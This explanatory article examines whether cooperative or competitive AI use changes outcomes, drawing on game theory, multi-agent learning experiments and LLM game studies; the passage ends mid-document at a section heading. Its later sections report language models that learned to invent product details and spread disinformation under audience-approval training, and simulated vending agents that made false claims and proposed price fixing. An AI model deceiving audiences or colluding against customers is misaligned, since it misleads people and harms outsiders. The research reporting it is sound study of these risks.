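# Whether Using AI to Cooperate or to Compete Changes Its Effects

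## What makes a use of AI cooperative or competitive?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) both to work together and to compete, often with the same methods. A language model can help two laboratories write a joint research plan, and it can also help one of them compete with the other for a grant. An AI system's orientation is cooperative when people build or use it to advance a goal the parties share, and competitive when they do so to gain at a rival's expense. Computer scientists, economists and AI policy researchers have studied whether orientation changes the technology's effects on its users and on everyone else.

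Most of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does under every combination of actions. The players may be people, firms or AI systems. An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

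### Opposed, shared and mixed interests

In a zero-sum situation, such as a game of Go between two programs, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states the condition as all players' rewards adding up to zero. Some writers prefer the term "constant-sum", which also covers the division of a fixed prize.

In a common-interest situation, all parties receive the same payoff and so want the same outcome. An example is a group of warehouse robots that one company owns and scores on the total number of parcels they move. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn against reading "the same goal" loosely. Two runners who both want the gold medal have opposed interests because only one can win it, whereas two members of a relay team win or lose together.

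AI systems that share a goal can still fail. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another copy on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Training is also difficult when all agents receive one common reward because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it is hard to work out how much each contributed to it.

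Most situations in life fall in between and are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars. Each car can take a motorway, worth 6 to it, or a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers the value to each car by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, because it gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car is on the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car is on the beachfront. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, for a total of 6. If they split up, the total would be 8, and by taking turns on the motorway they could average 4 each.

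Both cars taking the motorway is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is a prediction of where self-interested players will end up. The outcome need not be good for them, as the cars show, and it may be even worse for others. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision, such as the noise in a village when a navigation app sends a stream of cars through it.

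### The system, its principals and its developers

People who call an AI system cooperative or competitive may be referring to the system's objective, the relationship between the parties that deploy it, or the relationship between the companies that develop it.

Designers set an AI's objective through rewards in training or through instructions afterwards. Harris explains in *Cooperative AI* that a designer who rewards agents collectively creates a cooperative setting, while one who rewards them individually can create a competitive or mixed one. Simulated football combines cooperation and competition because team-mates share a reward that is the opposing team's loss, so each agent cooperates with its team-mates and competes against its opponents.

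The relation between principals is a separate matter, and Sourbut and colleagues keep it separate by defining two games over the same set of actions. The agent game has the payoffs that the machines pursue, and the principal game has the payoffs that the humans receive. A car may take the fastest route when its passenger would have preferred the one with a sea view, which is a failure of control. Or each car may serve its passenger faithfully and still end up in a traffic jam, which is a failure of cooperation. They show that even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays its best response, a failure of cooperation can leave the principals arbitrarily far below the best result open to them, and this can happen at the game's only equilibrium.

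*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2023) describes a game between two agents whose objectives are very close to the same human objective and differ only slightly from each other. Some outcomes are good for everyone, but the game's only equilibrium is the worst possible outcome. So an AI system that fully or almost fully shares its user's objective may still serve that user badly when it interacts with other such systems.

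Developers compete for customers and staff, and sometimes to be first, whatever their products are for. A company that sells a mediation tool, meant to help people agree, may compete bitterly with other companies selling one. That rivalry can affect the product. *Cooperative AI and Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's notes from a 2024 research retreat, predicted that those who reduce human oversight of their AI agents would gain a competitive advantage.

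The same use of AI can be cooperative in some of these relations and competitive in others. Suppose that engineers at two software companies cooperate on a pricing tool and sell it to competing shops on the same street. Each copy of the tool has the objective of raising one shop's profit. A small change to the code could give every copy the objective of raising the subscribing shops' combined profit. That objective would be cooperative, but the shops would still be rivals, and their customers could be worse off.

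In adversarial training, by contrast, a developer sets one AI system to attack another to find its weaknesses, so the two systems have opposed objectives but a single principal benefits. Hammond and colleagues include adversarial training and markets among the settings where people want AI systems to compete. They therefore classify situations both by whether the agents' objectives agree and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

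### How rare is pure conflict?

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that research on interacting AI systems had leaned towards zero-sum games, and proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. The famous results in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft all came from games of pure conflict. To test their impression of the research, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work were to work on situations of conflicting interest. The share was 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers.

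These figures show that machine-learning researchers leaned more towards zero-sum work than neighbouring fields did, but not that such work made up most of what they cited. Dafoe and colleagues call the keyword method a rough proxy. The count stops in 2020, so it does not cover later research on language models.

Researchers had good reasons to favor zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, and a computer can find such a strategy efficiently. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that these games have a clear winner, which makes progress easy to measure, and that playing stronger and stronger opponents is a natural way to train. None of this holds when interests are mixed. There may be many equilibria, and a player who follows one while the partner follows another can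 end up with very little.

Dafoe and colleagues then argue that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of them, the players have some interest in common. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by combining against the other. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) also concludes that zero-sum games are rarer than one might expect.

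But counting possible games doesn't show how often people meet each kind of situation, or how often they use AI in it. Two candidates for one seat, for example, are close to pure conflict, and both have good reason to buy the best software they can. Dafoe and colleagues state a belief about the real world but offer no measurements. Their belief is plausible, since even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the most destructive outcomes.

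A comment in *Nature* by Dafoe and five co-authors argued that it matters if researchers train AI systems on conflict and then deploy them where there are gains to share. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) reports that they thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Dafoe and colleagues had noted in 2020 that one technique from poker programs did carry over, later improving performance in mixed-motive games. But the transfer of a mathematical tool falls well short of showing that a system trained only to win will make a deal when it should.

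In theory, a competitive habit need not leave a player worse off. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, studied players who always use maximin, which means choosing the strategy whose worst possible result is least bad. Maximin is the rational rule in two-player zero-sum games. They constructed games with mutual gains in which two maximin players earn more against each other than two equilibrium players do, and in which a maximin player who meets an equilibrium player earns at least as much as that opponent. Provided both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there are games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium for both players, and still does when the payoffs change slightly. The proof does not show how often anyone plays such games, and it counts only the two players' payoffs.

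### Two sellers and their customers

The same use of AI can be cooperative or competitive depending on who else the outcome affects. In a simple example, two sellers offer the same item, which costs each of them $1 to supply, and each can charge either $3 or $2.20. There are 100 customers, who each buy one item from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both sellers charge $3, each sells 50 items at a margin of $2 and earns $100. If both charge $2.20, each sells 50 at a margin of $1.20 and earns $60. If one charges $2.20 and the other charges $3, the cheaper seller sells all 100 items and earns $120, and the other earns nothing.

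| | B charges $3 | B charges $2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $3** | A $100, B $100 | A $0, B $120 |
| **A charges $2.20** | A $120, B $0 | A $60, B $60 |

The reasoning in the car example also applies to seller A. If B charges $3, A earns $120 by undercutting and $100 by matching. If B charges $2.20, A earns $60 by matching and nothing by staying at $3. The lower price is better in both cases, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge $2.20. (A maximin player would also choose $2.20, since it earns at least $60, while charging $3 could earn nothing.) This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. If the sellers could choose any price, they would keep undercutting each other until the price was little above the $1 cost.

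To the sellers, this looks like a failure of cooperation, because together they earn $120 when they could have earned $200. But customers pay $220 in total at $2.20 and would pay $300 at $3, so the sellers' cooperation would cost customers the same $80 that the sellers would gain. The sellers have mixed motives towards each other, but as a pair they are in a zero-sum contest with their customers over the price.

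The equality depends on every customer buying at either price. If ten of them value the item at only $2.50, they won't buy it at $3. Customers as a group then lose $75 and the sellers gain $60, so $15 of the customers' loss goes to nobody.

Suppose each seller lets an AI system set its price. In a single day's trading, systems told to maximise their own seller's profit will each charge $2.20, while systems told to maximise the sellers' combined profit will charge $3. Changing the instruction from competitive to cooperative costs the customers, who had no part in it, $80. This is collusion, cooperation between rivals at the expense of customers or other outsiders.

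Selfish objectives don't guarantee that sellers will compete on price either. Suppose the sellers meet daily and each would respond to an undercut by charging $2.20 from then on. Undercutting then earns an extra $20 today but costs $40 on every later day, so it isn't worthwhile if the chance of another day's trading is at least one in three. Pricing software that meets the same rivals every day has the same kind of incentive, though it may not act on it in real markets.

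Dafoe and colleagues recognised this danger, listing price-fixing, students who share answers in an examination, and reputation systems that help criminals to trust one another. Even so, they hypothesise that large and widely spread gains in the ability to cooperate are good on balance, partly because cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate. They expect this direct benefit often to outweigh the harm to those left out. In the two-seller market, however, the harm is at least as large as the benefit. This case is consistent with the hypothesis only because the hypothesis requires the gains to be widely spread, and customers rarely have a pricing system of their own. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of welfare also leaves out the customers, because it averages only the principals' payoffs. With the two sellers as principals, it would rate $3 as the best possible outcome.

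It is not enough, then, to know that a system is cooperative. One has to ask who cooperates with whom, and who pays.

### What evidence would settle the question?

A convincing test would use the same AI system both to cooperate and to compete, and would count the gains and losses of outsiders as well as those of the people the system acts for. If the systems differ, a difference in results may come from their designers' skill or from the data. A study that leaves out outsiders will count the sellers' $3 as a success.

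To run the test in the two-seller market, researchers would use the same model in the same market, instruct it to maximise either its own shop's profit or the joint profit, and record what customers spend and what sellers earn. It would help to vary ownership separately, because customers lose the same $80 whether two owners collude or one owner holds both shops. A further run with human sellers and no AI would show how much of the effect comes from AI.

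Most studies lack one half of this test or the other. For example, Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment compared versions of the same model, but the goal was shared throughout. Nobody can run the full test on developers, because AI companies can't be randomly assigned to be rivals or partners. Researchers have to rely instead on theory, comparisons with other industries and the record of what the companies have done, which makes it much harder to separate the effect of rivalry from everything else that changed at the same time.

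## Does changing only the goal change how an AI system behaves?

Changing only the goal is easiest when an AI system learns by playing a game, because a researcher can alter one number in the reward and leave everything else the same. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) did this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* with Pong, an early video game in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. Each paddle was controlled by a separate neural network, which received only the screen image as input and learned by trial and error which movements brought more reward.

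The player who missed the ball always received −1. The player who scored received an amount called rho, which the researchers varied from +1 to −1. At +1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. At −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so both benefit from keeping it in play. Training ran for 12.5 million time steps at each of nine values of rho, and the two networks then played ten games against each other.

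| Reward for scoring (rho) | Paddle touches per point | Wall bounces per touch | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

At the competitive end of the table, players exchanged about seven shots per point and often bounced the ball off the walls. At the cooperative end, they averaged about 655 shots and almost never used the walls. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and kept hitting the ball straight across.

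The change between the two ends is not smooth. Touches stayed at about seven until rho fell below 0.5, then dropped to just over four, and then jumped from 6.20 to 409.50 between −0.5 and −0.75. Wall bounces peaked at 0.25 but otherwise declined as rho fell. Touches also varied widely at the two most cooperative settings, with standard deviations of about 535 and 543, because some rallies went on almost indefinitely and others ended. This spread comes from repeated games, not repeated training, so a second pair trained at 0.25 might not show the same peak in wall bounces.

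Based on the payoffs alone, the players should switch to cooperating once rho falls below zero, because neither can then earn more than zero and an endless rally is the best result for both. Yet at −0.25 and −0.5 they still lost the ball after five or six touches. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that their learning method, which is known to overestimate future rewards, may have delayed the switch. A designer who makes a goal more cooperative in small steps may therefore see no change in behaviour at first, and then a very large one.

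The player who has just scored must press a button to restart the game. When the reward for scoring was zero or below, the players stopped choosing to press it, so play resumed only when a random action pressed it for them. They were penalised for losing the ball but not rewarded for rallying, so the safest choice was not to serve.

### New opponents and new partners

The Pong players only faced the player they had trained with. Many of the best-known game programs learned in a similar way, through self-play, in which an agent practises against copies or past versions of itself. Programs for Go, Dota and StarCraft learned largely this way and then performed impressively against human experts. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) attributed the programs' success against people, despite training against copies, to the competitive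 nature of the games.

The paper's example uses two small games in which the AI moves first and a human second. In the zero-sum game, the AI picks the branch where it would get 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human makes a mistake, which raises the AI's score to 7. In the common-interest game, the AI picks the branch where both would get 8 points if the human played well. The human makes a mistake here too, which lowers both scores to 1, the worst result in the game.

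Partners can fail together even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they block each other and earn nothing. Self-play, in which a robot trains with copies of itself, will settle on one of the two rules by chance. Either kind of robot scores perfectly with its own copies, but a keep-left robot paired with a keep-right robot scores zero.

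Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent. A strategy learned against copies can therefore also work against unfamiliar opponents. But self-play may only come close to an equilibrium, so a strong program can still have weaknesses that never showed up in games against its copies.

### Cooking with strangers

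To test the argument about partners, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for the delivery. The researchers trained some agents through self-play and others within a population of agents. They trained a third kind with a model that imitated human players, which they built from recordings of about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens.

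They then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one kind of agent, and had them play in all five kitchens. The agents that had trained with the human model scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, their advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

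In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents behaved much like the robots in the corridor. For each part of the job, they expected traffic to move either clockwise or counterclockwise. People had no such preference, so they and the agents kept colliding until the human gave way. Agents trained with the human model tended to adapt to the human's choice of direction when they carried onions.

The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues guess that people work out an agent's habits and adjust to them, which hides part of the agent's failure. Their experiment supports the claim that self-play prepares agents poorly for cooperation. But it varied the training partner and kept the goal the same, so the comparison with competition rests on the theory and on results from other games.

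They also suspected that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. Later researchers tried this, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined it with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They first trained several self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens. Then they trained a new agent to play with those agents, including early versions that still played badly, and also to predict what would happen next. When the new agent played with 73 human participants in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored significantly higher than agents trained with five earlier methods. The participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

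Training in varied surroundings was not enough by itself. In a simpler task, both players must stand on the same square to earn a reward. With an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar place, agents that had trained in many places but only with copies of themselves scored about half as much as agents trained with the new method.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes another method, which trains an agent to handle partners with deliberately different habits. In the ring kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than the average of 3.25 they reached with an expert human (p = 0.045). So poor play with strangers is a weakness of training an agent with copies of itself, and researchers can reduce it by supplying more varied partners.

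Self-play partners can vary only so much, though, because all of them are trained to get the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, in a kitchen where tomato soup takes extra steps. None of the practice partners would make tomato soup, and the agent trained with them spoiled the human's soup. Both players receive the same points, but the human also wants to avoid onions, a preference the score doesn't reflect.

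### When competition builds skill, and when it doesn't

Training against an opponent that keeps improving helped produce the Go programs, and it can also produce skills that nobody asked for. In a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI published in 2019, the hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them, although the rewards depended only on who was seen. The hiders also shared a reward, so the skill came from cooperation within a team as well as rivalry between teams.

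Results were less favourable in a more open setting. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put four agents in a Minecraft-like world with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal and making a stone pickaxe. In the basic version, each agent earned a point for each of its own achievements. The researchers added competition by letting agents attack one another, with the attacker gaining 1 point and the victim losing 0.5. They added cooperation by giving all four agents the group's combined reward. Total achievements fell in both cases.

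The fall under competition is hard to interpret. The attack setting added a new action as well as a new reward, and an agent that earns a point for hitting its neighbour has less reason to look for coal. It may have become good at fighting, which the count of achievements doesn't measure. The contest also wasn't zero-sum, because each attack added about half a point to the pair's total, so two agents that took turns hitting each other could both make a net gain for a while. The result does count against the idea that more competition will always push agents towards more complex behaviour.

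Agents in the basic version also helped each other, although each was pursuing its own points and had no reason to help. Some achievements require a crafting table, and an agent can save work by using one that another agent has built. When agents used a table, it was their own less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance with four agents. Sharing a world can make the relation between self-interested agents partly cooperative, whatever their designer intended.

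### Which agent earned the reward?

A more likely explanation for the fall in achievements under the shared reward is the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which agents contributed to a common reward. Suppose four agents divide all rewards equally, and one finds a reward of 1 just as another walks into a wall. Each receives 0.25, so the second agent learns to treat walking into a wall as mildly rewarding. It will unlearn this only after walking into the wall many more times when no other agent is successful. Ye and colleagues think this noisy signal probably caused their result, though they did not test it separately.

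An older experiment comes closer to changing only the goal. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, let three standard learning programs move around a network of nine cells and collect positive and negative rewards. In the competitive version, each program kept the rewards it found, except that programs in the same cell split them. In the cooperative version, every program received the average of all the rewards found. The programs, the cells and the possible moves stayed the same.

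The cooperative version gave worse average results than the competitive one when a fourth agent moved at random. That agent's luck affected everyone's reward, regardless of their own moves. When Insa-Cabrera and colleagues removed the random agent and allowed 100,000 steps, the cooperative version did slightly better than the competitive one, though the gain varied between programs. Agents that share a reward have reason to spread out, since two in the same cell collect only one reward between them.

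These agents were very simple, and later methods estimate each agent's contribution separately. Still, the experiment shows that a goal can be better for the group but harder to learn. Researchers who stop training early or add one unreliable team-mate may conclude that cooperation doesn't help, when the agents have not had enough time to learn it.

### Language models and the wording of a goal

Researchers usually change a language model's goal by editing the prompt, which contains the rules, payoffs and objective, rather than by retraining the model. Other changes to the prompt may affect behavior just as much, so it helps to distinguish between the game's payoffs, the objective in the prompt, and any advice on how to play.

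Many of these experiments use the public goods game. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool by a number such as 1.6, and all players share it equally. With four players, each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. When each player starts with 10 tokens, all four end with 16 if they contribute everything and with 10 if they contribute nothing. A player who keeps all its tokens while the others contribute all of theirs ends with 22, so each player has an incentive to free-ride.

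Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes language models more or less willing to contribute. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason or reflect before choosing. They also compared existing models with and without built-in reasoning, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish those who broke a norm. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

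*Corrupted by Reasoning* found a similar gap in a public goods game where players could also pay to reward or punish others. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model without built-in reasoning, contributed about 90 per cent, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series of reasoning models averaged about 40 per cent, although the payoffs were the same for all the models. Some of the reasoning models wrote out the argument for free-riding before they acted on it. But the gap may come from many differences in how Meta and OpenAI trained their models, so Li and Shirado's comparisons within one company's models are better evidence that reasoning itself matters.

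Those results concern models from 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neighbours in a network of 625 agents. With identical payoffs and an identical network, the nine models reached markedly different levels of cooperation. Versions of a model with some of their safety training removed also behaved differently from the original. Giving the agents different personas, by contrast, made little difference. The study suggests that one model's results are a poor predictor of another's, though it didn't test any of the most capable closed models of 2026.

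In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) varied the prompt given to a more recent model, Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, agents bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round profit moved to the Nash equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their total profit over all rounds recognised that the game would repeat but changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

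A third prompt kept the objective of maximising the agent's own total profit but added advice on how to do so. The advice included the point that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and their costs would fall. The suggested strategy was to make a low bid as a signal, match an opponent who bid low, and punish one who didn't. With this prompt, the agents cut their bids together and approached the highest joint profit.

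When two bidders each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 at the equilibrium. Each receives half the resource, which is worth 1 to it, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but its profit rises to 0.9. The temptation to cheat is strong, since a bidder who raises its bid to 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1 earns about 1.21 in that round. The prompt's advice to punish cheating addresses this temptation.

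None of the three prompts told an agent to care about the other's profit. The payoffs were the same under all three, and the second and third prompts set the same objective, yet only the agents with the advice cooperated reliably. Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when they have information that the game has several rounds and isn't zero-sum, and they point to mentions of fairness in the models' written reasoning. But their main demonstration used a prompt that explained how to cooperate and why it would be profitable, so it is better evidence that the model can follow a cooperative strategy than that it would find one without help.

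The cooperation was also fragile. In a second game, where agents chose quantities and the price depended on the total, two agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and reduced it to the jointly best 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first backed down. Cooperation decayed as the last round approached, because agents could no longer be punished in later rounds. It also failed when agents valued the product very differently, and when several agents could see only the total and not each other's choices. An agent needs only the total to work out its own profit, so this last failure came from how the game was presented to the model, with the payoffs unchanged.

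In the bidding game, the bidders' joint profit leaves out the seller. The two bidders pay the seller a total of 1 when they each bid 0.5, and 0.2 when they each bid 0.1. They receive the same shares in both cases, so the 0.8 they gain by cooperating comes entirely from the seller.

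## What do language models do when they compete for customers, votes and attention?

A language model that writes messages for a shop, a candidate or a publisher has more ways to compete than an agent in a bidding game, which can only choose a number. The model can exaggerate, invent facts or propose a deal with a rival. Researchers have studied this behavior by training models to win over an audience and by letting models run competing businesses in a simulation.

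### Training a model on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether training a model to win customers, votes or likes also makes it less honest. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about contests in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up with the others. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

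The researchers used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, the models wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronics product. In the election task, they turned a candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, they turned a news article into a post. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

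The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each character had a short biography, and some, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, came from films. For every item, the model wrote two messages. Each character then wrote its thoughts on both and picked one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to be more likely to produce the message most characters had picked and the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict each character's comments on both messages. Comments can give details that votes don't, such as which phrase worked.

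One example is a pitch for a watch case. Before training, the pitch didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft and flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A shopper who sees only the pitch can't tell that the detail is invented, so an audience may well reward it.

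To measure misconduct, El and Zou had a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its source and answer yes-or-no questions. For sales, they asked whether the pitch involved unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. For speeches and posts, they asked about disinformation, defined as any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This definition would count a true figure from the writing model's training data as disinformation, and it would miss an invented quotation with no number in it. They also asked whether speeches used populist language and whether posts encouraged dangerous or illegal acts.

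### What the headline percentages measure

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

The figures for sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above 50 per cent in head-to-head contests with the untrained model, whereas the misconduct figures are relative changes. A rise from 1 per cent of messages to 2 per cent would therefore count as a 100 per cent increase.

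Two of the pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3 comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 comes from Llama after text feedback. In the elections pair, the vote share figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. The table below puts each misconduct figure next to the win rate of the same trained model.

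| Misconduct | Model and training | Before | After | Relative change | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 55.9% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 52.4% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 52.4% |
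| Disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 57.5% |
| Encouragement of harm in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 57.5% |

The increase in misleading pitches, from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024, is small enough to be noise. GPT-4o judged each set three times, and in two of the three rounds it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. The whole difference comes from the other round, in which it flagged 18 before and 28 after.

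The result for Qwen's posts is much firmer. Flagged posts rose from about 17 before training to 49 after, with little variation between rounds. But the three rounds repeated only the judging, so they don't show how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again.

Across both models, both training methods and all five kinds of misconduct, the rate of misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 per cent with one training method and 5.53 per cent with the other, even though the trained models won more likes. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. With this audience, misconduct rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, and the average change in disinformation in speeches was zero, but the trained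 models mostly won by larger margins than in the first experiment. How much training increases misconduct seems to depend heavily on what the audience likes.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Participants whom El and Zou showed pairs of pitches preferred the one from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to its simulated win rate. But misleading claims can explain very little of the gain. Even if each of the three or four extra misleading pitches had won every customer instead of half, they would have added less than 0.2 points to the win rate, out of a total gain of 5.9. A seller could discard every pitch GPT-4o flagged as misleading and keep most of the extra sales, unless GPT-4o missed many milder exaggerations.

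### Rivalry or approval?

El and Zou's experiment can't separate the effect of competition, which they blame, from the simpler effect of training a model to please its audience. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and the prompts for pitches and posts didn't mention a rival. Developers commonly train chatbots in much the same way, by having people choose the better of two answers. If customers like exaggeration, a model trained on their approval could learn to exaggerate even when the seller has no competitors.

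A fairer test would train one copy of a model on whether customers buy a product shown alone and another on whether they choose it over a rival's, with the same amount of feedback for each. A third copy, trained on whether customers are still satisfied once they know the facts, would also help. If the third copy's pitches were honest, the problem would be asking customers before they know the facts.

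Rivalry more clearly helps explain why firms might choose such training. El and Zou argue that a company gains the sales while the public bears most of the harm from false claims, which makes those claims an externality. Customers in the sales task always buy one of two products, so sales are zero-sum. If both sellers trained their models equally well, each would again make half the sales, but customers would still receive the extra misleading pitches.

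### Competing vending machines

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and they wrote single messages to an audience that couldn't reply. In Vending-Bench, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, more capable models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the single-agent version, the model buys stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles refund demands. The main score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

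Vending-Bench Arena usually has four agents run separate businesses at the same location and serve the same customers. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and drops out if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. Agents can see one another's prices and stock, send private emails, and transfer money or goods. Each agent's score is its own profit.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 leading models wrote over 20 simulated years. One co-author, Lukas Petersson, works at Andon Labs. The agents' instructions were to run the business profitably. The researchers could read archived copies of 52 of the 58 prompts, and found no mention of deception or collusion, whether to allow or forbid it.

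Li and colleagues count an email as misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to fix retail prices or otherwise limit competition for customers. In one example, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Such an invitation counts even if nobody acts on it.

An email that suggests pooling an order to meet a wholesaler's minimum counts as neutral, because four vending machines are too small to hurt a large supplier. But a retail price agreement takes away customers' choice. The classification therefore depends on whom the agents' cooperation harms, as it did for the two sellers who could charge $3 or $2.20. Li and colleagues measured what the emails contained, but did not estimate how much more customers paid as a result.

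They classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 16.6 per cent). Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations and in 59 of the 79 cases of one agent running one business.

### More false claims than collusion

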